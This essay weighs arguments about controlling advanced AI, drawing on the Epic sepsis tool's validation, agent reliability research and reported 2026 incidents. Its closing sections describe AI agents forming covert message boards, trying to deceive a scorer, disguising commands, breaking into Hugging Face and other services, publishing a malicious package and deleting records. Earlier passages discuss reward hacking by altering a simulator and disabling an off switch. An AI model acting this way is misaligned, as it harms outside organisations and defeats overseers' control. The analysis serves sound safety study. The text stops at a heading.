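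Narayanan and Kapoor also think the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its technical progress. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he predicted the technology of the next few years with what they call eerie accuracy, but he later conceded that he was mostly wrong about its effects on society. AI has not manipulated elections on the scale many people feared, and few expected chatbots' flattery to contribute to delusions in some users. If the effects are this hard to foresee, people need ways to notice harm early and respond to it.

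### Why a safe model is not enough

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay from AI Snake Oil, argues that the safety of an output usually depends on who uses it and where. The essay gives the example of an email that warns of a deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment, which is normal office correspondence unless the attachment steals passwords. A model that writes the email never sees the attachment, so it would have to refuse to write emails to reliably avoid helping with such fraud.

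The same problem arises with more serious misuse. Most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are ordinary biology questions. A model that told only the truth could still help a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later. The essay cites research that found true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy on social media 50 times as much as false material did.

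The essay therefore recommends putting most defences against misuse outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal much more about the user's intentions than any single request does. The essay allows some exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

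Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which takes skill. Cullen is right, and the original essay is closer to this view than its title suggests, since it says that training models to refuse is useful but insufficient.

The essay's argument has also weakened as AI has changed. It fits a chatbot that handles one request at a time, but an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the message has most of the context it would need to recognise the fraud. The essay also deals mainly with misuse. If training has given a model a goal that nobody intended, part of the problem is in the model and will persist wherever it is deployed. It is harder to say whether outside safeguards could contain such a model if it were far more capable than people.

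### A hospital warning system that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone had published an independent evaluation.

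*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The study used clinical criteria and diagnostic codes to identify the patients who developed sepsis, then checked the scores the tool had given them.

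Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Wong and colleagues also checked whether doctors could learn anything new from the correct alerts. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the people an early warning was most likely to help.

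A common measure of such tools is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The tool also used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. As a result, it had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected the disease.

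Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the tool to Michigan's patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Singh agreed that the definitions differed and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. But hospitals buy an early warning system to learn about sepsis before their staff notice it. And if the tool needs calibrating to local patients, each hospital has to test it on its own patients.

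A one-month trial would have exposed the problem. Michigan had about 240 cases of sepsis a month, so by calculating the scores without showing them to staff, the hospital could have estimated the share of missed cases to within about six percentage points. It could have found the other flaw without a trial by asking how Epic had defined the start of sepsis.

Later studies mostly confirmed the result. The Hospitalist reported that a 2024 study, which left out cases clinicians had already recognised, found that the tool missed 80% of high-risk cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patient records and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

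Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site. To compare the sites, they found the alert threshold at which the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

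| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

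### What each safeguard prevents

A hospital that tests an AI tool on its own patients does not have to rely on results from patients elsewhere. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, tested the second version of the sepsis tool this way before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool scored patients in 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. Its AUROC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis the hospitals had used to train it. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early step in checking for sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

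Test results go out of date, so monitoring has to continue after installation. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The unchanged software was scoring a different patient population. Counting alerts would reveal a jump like this, but to find the cases the tool misses, a hospital has to compare the scores with what later happened to the patients.

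Limited permissions reduce the damage an AI system can do when it goes wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could not have done this if its account had lacked permission to delete the database. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, rather than letting it use an employee's login. This also limits the damage when an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

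A fail-safe makes a system stop or hand over to a person when it can no longer work properly, so that a fault does not lead to a confident wrong action. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis tool's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan this left 30% of sepsis patients without a usable score before they became ill. Ignoring a bad score is sensible, but it is safe only if staff check those patients in some other way and do not mistake a missing score for a low risk.

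In an audit, someone independent examines the evidence, so the people who sell or run a system are not its only judges. Hospitals had been using Epic's tool for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. An auditor needs records of what the system did and what happened afterwards, so an organisation has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

Incident reporting can prevent the same failure from recurring elsewhere. Airlines learn from each other's accidents because investigators publish what they find, and Rabanser and colleagues want a similar culture for AI agents. But publishing findings does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's tool.

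This is partly why a named person should be responsible for each system and have the authority to switch it off. Otherwise everyone can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. At Duke University's hospital, a team of specialised nurses handled the alerts from a different tool, Sepsis Watch. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the nurses had to phone doctors about patients they had not seen themselves, which reversed the usual hierarchy and caused some tension at first. The hospital had to change how people worked as well as install software, a small example of the adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

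The effort can be worthwhile. Popular Science reported that a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University caught 82% of cases and reduced deaths by nearly 20%. Its patients and methods differed from Michigan's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that sepsis is not too hard to predict.

### Capable agents that are not dependable

The sepsis tool does one thing, whereas an AI agent may take dozens of different actions to finish a task. Companies usually report how often an agent succeeds, but somebody deciding whether to leave it unsupervised also needs to know how predictable its failures are. An agent that always fails at refunds is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the company can have a person handle refunds.

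Rabanser and colleagues published a first version of their study in February 2026 and later expanded it to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 24 months. They tested the models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

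They borrowed their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changes in data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. To measure these, they ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

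One consistency measure shows how this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. Over five attempts, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent with an 80% success rate could therefore score high if it always solves the same 80% of tasks, or low if it might fail any task on any attempt.

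Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely noticeable on the GAIA benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Newer models broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

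The agents' confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had become worse. Without that ability, even a perfectly calibrated agent doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time could report 70% confidence in every answer.

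The study is limited because it covers only two sets of tasks, relies on a language model to judge safety, and uses measures that involve some subjective choices. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote it, also have a stake in the result, since unreliable agents would help explain why AI's effects arrive slowly. To guard against bias, the team chose its measures before running the experiments. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate those that set records in the autumn of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

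In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt this because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. High accuracy might also make the problem unimportant, but they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. An agent that handles 1,000 payments a day would get ten wrong every day at 99% accuracy, and about one wrong every hundred days at 99.999%.

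Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent should have to meet stricter standards the more it does without supervision. A programmer can use an assistant that is right 90% of the time, because the programmer reads the code before running it. An unattended agent with the same accuracy could be unacceptable. But the sepsis tool is a reason for some caution about relying on human checks. When seven in eight alerts are false, the people checking them have good reason to stop paying attention.

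### Who decides whether to use it?

These safeguards make a system work better once somebody has decided to use it. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, also wants the people affected to have a say in whether a system is used. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp), says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but rejects superintelligence and human-level AI as the sole focus of policy.

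They object to the assumption that such systems are inevitable. If legislators accept it, they ask how to align a superintelligence with human values and never ask whether anyone should build one. This is a fair criticism of executives who announce that human-level AI is coming, but not of people like Krueger, who want companies to stop because they think stopping is possible.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad. They point out that such calculations make any present injustice look trivial, including violations of rights that they think no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. They argue that the long-term and near-term views will remain in conflict until the long-term side gives up this method. But many people worry about extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, and they can reject the calculations and still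 worry about AI.

Their better argument is that the two concerns overlap. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to organise a response to a catastrophic threat. They consider this path to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misalignment, but offer no evidence for comparing the two. If they are right, protecting rights now is also a precaution against later disasters.

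AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights and investigates particular systems in use. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it examined chatbots' safeguards against political misinformation and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. A company that tested them only with national leaders' names would have missed the problem.

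## Would careful implementation be enough against a superintelligent system?

The safeguards that work for hospital software and customer-service agents depend on people who understand what the system is doing and can step in. A superintelligence would be better than its supervisors at nearly everything, which might include evading their oversight. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two popular arguments that careful people could keep humanity safe anyway. They assembled both from interviews and opinion pieces, so any given critic may not accept every premise.

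### The argument from human frailty

Human frailty here means the ordinary limitations of people and organisations, such as ignorance, bias, recklessness and greed. A designer may fail to foresee how a system will behave, a user may trust it too much, and a regulator may protect an industry instead of the public. The premises, lightly condensed, are as follows.

1. AI can threaten humanity's survival only in combination with human frailty.
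2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. People already have good reasons to do this, whatever they think about extinction.
4. If work that is worth doing anyway would reduce the threat, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

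LeCun reasons similarly about the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blames the break-ins on poor oversight and design and calls them "totally preventable". He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

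LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But any accident is preventable if everyone involved does the right thing, and his argument works only if there is some assurance that they will. He himself thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. It also isn't reassuring that the agents did what people asked, because doing exactly what someone asks can still cause harm, as in the story of King Midas.

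Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. They imagine several groups of careful researchers working independently, whose results become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can fairly reply that combining the results without checking was careless, or that the groups should have talked to each other. But anyone who traces a technological disaster back far enough will find a human decision that could have gone differently. If all such decisions count as frailty, the first premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

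A broad definition also weakens the second premise. Gravity is a necessary condition of plane crashes, but nobody makes flying safer by reducing gravity. Similarly, companies can fix leaky sandboxes but cannot get rid of human error in general. The argument therefore works only for particular mistakes that people know how to correct, and someone still has to show that those mistakes are the ones that matter.

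That makes the fourth premise doubtful too. Finding out which mistakes would matter with a superintelligence requires studying how it might escape control. For instance, a company won't check whether a model behaves well only during tests if it has never considered that possibility. Swoboda and colleagues add that a defender would have to explain why people cannot work on ordinary failings and takeover scenarios at the same time.

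They also question whether people can overcome their frailties well enough. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of research and disagree completely about the danger, so at least one of them is badly wrong. If such experts can be so wrong, it would be rash to assume people will find and fix the right mistakes in time.

LeCun is more optimistic because he expects AI to improve gradually. He told journalists in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. He said AI advances step by step in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity.

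Gradual progress would help because people could learn from small failures, as airlines have learned from crashes. But this only works if people survive the failure and can still make changes. Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance with a misaligned superintelligence, so the lessons would have to come from weaker systems that fail in similar ways.

### LeCun's objection about motives

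LeCun's more basic reason for not worrying is that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, as he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019. The two went together in our evolutionary history because clever primates gained status and left more offspring. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent, but they mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

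In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) compares AI development to the domestication of animals, since developers choose which systems to keep and build on, selecting for friendliness and obedience. He is answering Dan Hendrycks, who thinks the race between AI companies already subjects their systems to something like natural selection. A summary of Boudry's essay at Human Progress adds that a well-designed system can have conditional goals that people control from outside.

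Domestication is a better comparison than natural selection for most of what AI companies do. But breeders can select only for behaviour they observe, so a system that behaved well whenever people were watching would be selected too. Breeders have also always been much more intelligent than their animals, and developers would not have that advantage over a superintelligent system.

The main reply to LeCun is that a machine can resist shutdown without any instinct to survive. Stuart Russell made this argument to him in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores one point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its average score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, and the effort of doing so takes 0.01 points off its score, its average is 0.99.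 A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though its only goal is to deliver coffee.

LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards, just as only very foolish carmakers would leave out brakes. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 points for touching the switch would be enough to deter the robot from disabling it, because doing so would then score only 0.89. But the penalty would not cover other ways the robot could prevent shutdown, such as locking the person out of the kitchen or talking them out of pressing the switch.

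Russell pointed out that Facebook, where LeCun then worked, had set its software to maximise clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun replied that Facebook had changed the objective once it saw the side effects. Facebook's software could not stop the company from making that change. The worry is that a superintelligent system would have both a reason and the ability to prevent such a correction.

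LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a will to survive. The reply applies only to systems that plan ahead to achieve a goal and whose designers have not made them indifferent to interruption, so it doesn't show that every AI system will resist shutdown. Whether training produces such systems depends on the training method, and we can't determine it from evolutionary history.

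### Danger from competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show mathematically that a list of penalties will not be enough. They study agents whose designers fix an objective in advance and score only the outcome.

In one example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to run its grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because it could hardly write code the company would accept.

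They define a catastrophe by comparing two extremes. A robot with a random control program falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with disastrous results. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two. To keep a very capable agent above the threshold, its designers have to give it enough information about what they want, and the main theorem sets a minimum:

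bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designers have to divide by p because most of the safe outcomes they might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so they need to describe a great many alternatives.

How demanding this is depends partly on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version, suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in a thousand is safe, the agent has to reach a safe one at least half the time, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody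 has measured how rare safe outcomes are for a real system.

The theorem also assumes that when an agent learns one outcome is bad, it learns nothing about similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and still expect the requirement to be enormous. But an agent that has learned from human writing may be able to generalise about what people want much more widely than these groups allow.

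The paper is useful mainly because it describes how a disaster could happen without obvious carelessness. Designers can fix each flaw they find, but there may be too many possible flaws to list in advance. LeCun could answer that giving a superintelligence a fixed objective would itself be careless. That would bring back the problem of counting every failure as frailty, but it also suggests a specific remedy, continually updating the objective as the agent works. Marklund and colleagues consider this promising, but they leave open whether it would prevent a catastrophe and what would happen with systems whose developers stop training them before release, as companies commonly do.

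One of their results supports focusing on how AI is built and deployed. If designers limit an agent's capabilities by the right amount, training it on even a crude objective can make it more useful than an untrained agent without causing a catastrophe. Limiting capabilities this way is good advice for anyone building ordinary AI, but it would protect people from superintelligence only by preventing the system from becoming superintelligent.

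### The checkpoints argument

The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct grants that a superintelligence is possible and might have dangerous goals. It has three premises.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leaving it switched on once it becomes a threat.
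3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

One answer is that people can prevent disaster by making good decisions. In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer". His solution was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious people using it.

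*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by four AI researchers including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, gives the fullest version of the argument. They start with how one species drives another to extinction, by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. This doesn't require superior intelligence. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out many animals that were more intelligent than plants.

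They argue that none of the three applies to current AI. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It can't hunt people unless somebody gives it weapons, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligence could do without us only if machines ran every mine, power station, chip factory and shipping route. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, so they expect full automation to take a long time and people to have a chance to intervene at every major step. Until then, they think, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need us as we need plants for oxygen.

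The slow pace of robotics is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after it was built. The comparison with plants is less comforting, because people depend on plants but still clear forests and decide which crops to grow. A system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some of them alive, at least until it could replace them, but no reason to leave them in charge.

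A superintelligent system might also persuade people to build the power stations or use the weapons on its behalf. Richards and colleagues recommend the defences people use against online fraud, such as training and better software. These would help against a system about as persuasive as a human fraudster, but would be much less dependable against a far more persuasive one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is possible.

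### Before and after

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. Once it exists, it can anticipate attempts to stop it. It could earn money by trading, impersonate people, and break into military networks through previously unknown security flaws, so it would not need anyone to give it weapons. Before anyone decided to switch it off, it might have stored copies of itself elsewhere or become so essential to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

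A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, but that doesn't mean it could break into any computer or run anywhere. A very large model might need a data centre, which would limit where its copies could hide. Still, anyone who relies on the off switch has to show that people would notice the danger in time. Schmidt's question assumed that they would, but they would have no warning if the system concealed its aims until it was ready to act.

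Having many checkpoints can also give people a false sense of security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five checkpoints and people have an 80% chance of stopping a danger at each. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five only about once in 3,000 times. But if there is also a 10% chance that something defeats every checkpoint at once, such as a system successfully hiding its intentions, the danger gets through slightly more than 10% of the time. Adding another five checkpoints would make almost no difference.

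### Competition and the decision not to build

The decision whether to build the system is the most promising checkpoint, because nothing superintelligent exists yet to interfere with it. Swoboda and colleagues think this checkpoint works only if people recognise that the next system would be dangerous and get everyone to agree not to build it, and that people may fail at either.

It is hard to recognize a dangerous model in advance because large models sometimes show abilities that their developers did not predict. Methods for examining a model's internal workings can also produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Experts may therefore never agree that the next model is the dangerous one.

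Even if they did agree, Pinker's advice would work only if everyone capable of building the system followed it. If ten companies and governments could build it, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse would be only about 35%. Each might also reason that its own restraint would achieve little if a rival went ahead.

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but no leading AI company joined, and the companies went on to release more powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that companies will not act responsibly when much more money is at stake. This is only moderate evidence, because companies that didn't think their 2023 models were dangerous had little reason to stop. By September 2026, Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace. But a company that wants the whole industry to slow down may still be unwilling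 to slow down alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that races of this kind are an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered most of the harm. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay for the harm. They add that the more careful self-driving car companies have done better. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo.

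They see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not lead to an arms race. Their analysis excludes military AI.

These examples show that competition doesn't have to make an industry unsafe. But regulators mostly acted after accidents had shown what was wrong, and each accident harmed a limited number of people. Governments could not make a company pay for a disaster that nobody survived. The comparison with nuclear power also assumes that the damage stays local, which is unlikely if the danger is software that can spread through the internet. Excluding military AI also weakens the argument, because a government that thinks a rival is close to building a decisive weapon has the strongest motive to ignore a warning.

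### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment. They would concentrate on preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they try to make sure those systems have good intentions.

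They consider alignment one extreme, because it leaves safety decisions to the AI. At the other extreme, a person approves every action, which usually means the person stops paying attention or a faster, less careful competitor wins. Audits, monitoring and limits on access, which organisations already use for other software, fall between the two. They also suggest having simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones, and designing systems so that people can reverse what an agent does.

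But they state openly that they expect control to be manageable on the condition that AI does not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They call the alternative, building a vastly superior mind and keeping it in a box, "a terrifying prospect".

The AI Futures Project agrees that control matters while AI is close to the human level, and that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it doubts that AI will stay near the human level, and it expects these methods to fail once a system is far above it.

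The AI Futures Project borrows an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that computer users face either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or somebody else. A good password will stop most criminals, but Mossad will find another way in. Ordinary security also depends on assumptions that people rarely notice: that their spam filter is not plotting against them, that no attacker will devote a nation's resources to them, and that a hacker cannot overthrow the legal system. A hostile superintelligence could violate all three. Intelligence agencies can't rely on those assumptions, so they work hard to find out whether their own employees are loyal. The project concludes that people should avoid creating such an enemy.

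That is sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence loyal. Intelligence agencies also restrict what each employee can see, because they know some disloyal people will pass the checks. Their practice supports using both alignment and control, and suggests waiting if neither is good enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will also have advanced AI and can examine the inside of a system they suspect. This defense works best when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with mathematical proofs. To check a business plan or a new drug, people would need a capable AI and some reason to trust it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

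Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge several ways their optimism about accidents could be wrong. For example, an agent belonging to an obscure company might escape and copy itself. They treat this as misalignment, which they consider the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their claim that control is enough therefore depends partly on the belief that the systems most likely to defeat it will not appear.

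## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show?

Arguments about whether people can control advanced AI used to rest mostly on thought experiments. Since the summer of 2026 there have been real cases to examine, in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests run by AI companies and a British government institute.

All the main incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an AI agent has to break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove that it got in. The testers wanted to know the most the models could do, so they had switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. Investigators often write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, by which they mean what it wrote in its reasoning and then did. Their findings don't depend on whether the agent was conscious.

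### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to get the flag using only that flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them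 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags they had to submit. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

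The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined in anyway, though at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised commands as other commands. The examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

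The agents reached private database records and private code at Hugging Face. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, reports that they also compromised accounts on four other online services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that parts of the company's own research infrastructure were also affected, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many had already stopped at the same moment a day earlier, and the investigators don't know why.

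OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the affected software with a copy that contained none of the old messages, and resumed on 7 July. Within a day, new agents were exchanging messages. This suggests that the behaviour was a tendency of the models, perhaps learned in training, rather than an accident of one test.

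OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public details from the report, though the investigators say they flagged any removal that mattered. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

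### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and announced three intrusions on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises that the same outside company had built. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

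In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected organisations, published a malicious package in the public library where most Python programmers get their tools. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

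In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In one experiment, the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when it had a task to finish.

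Anthropic was investigating its own product, so its more reassuring findings deserve some caution. It reports that none of the four models coordinated with other agents, hid what it had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's admission that its first explanation was too generous is more credible, since the company had an interest in keeping that explanation. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

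### The British test

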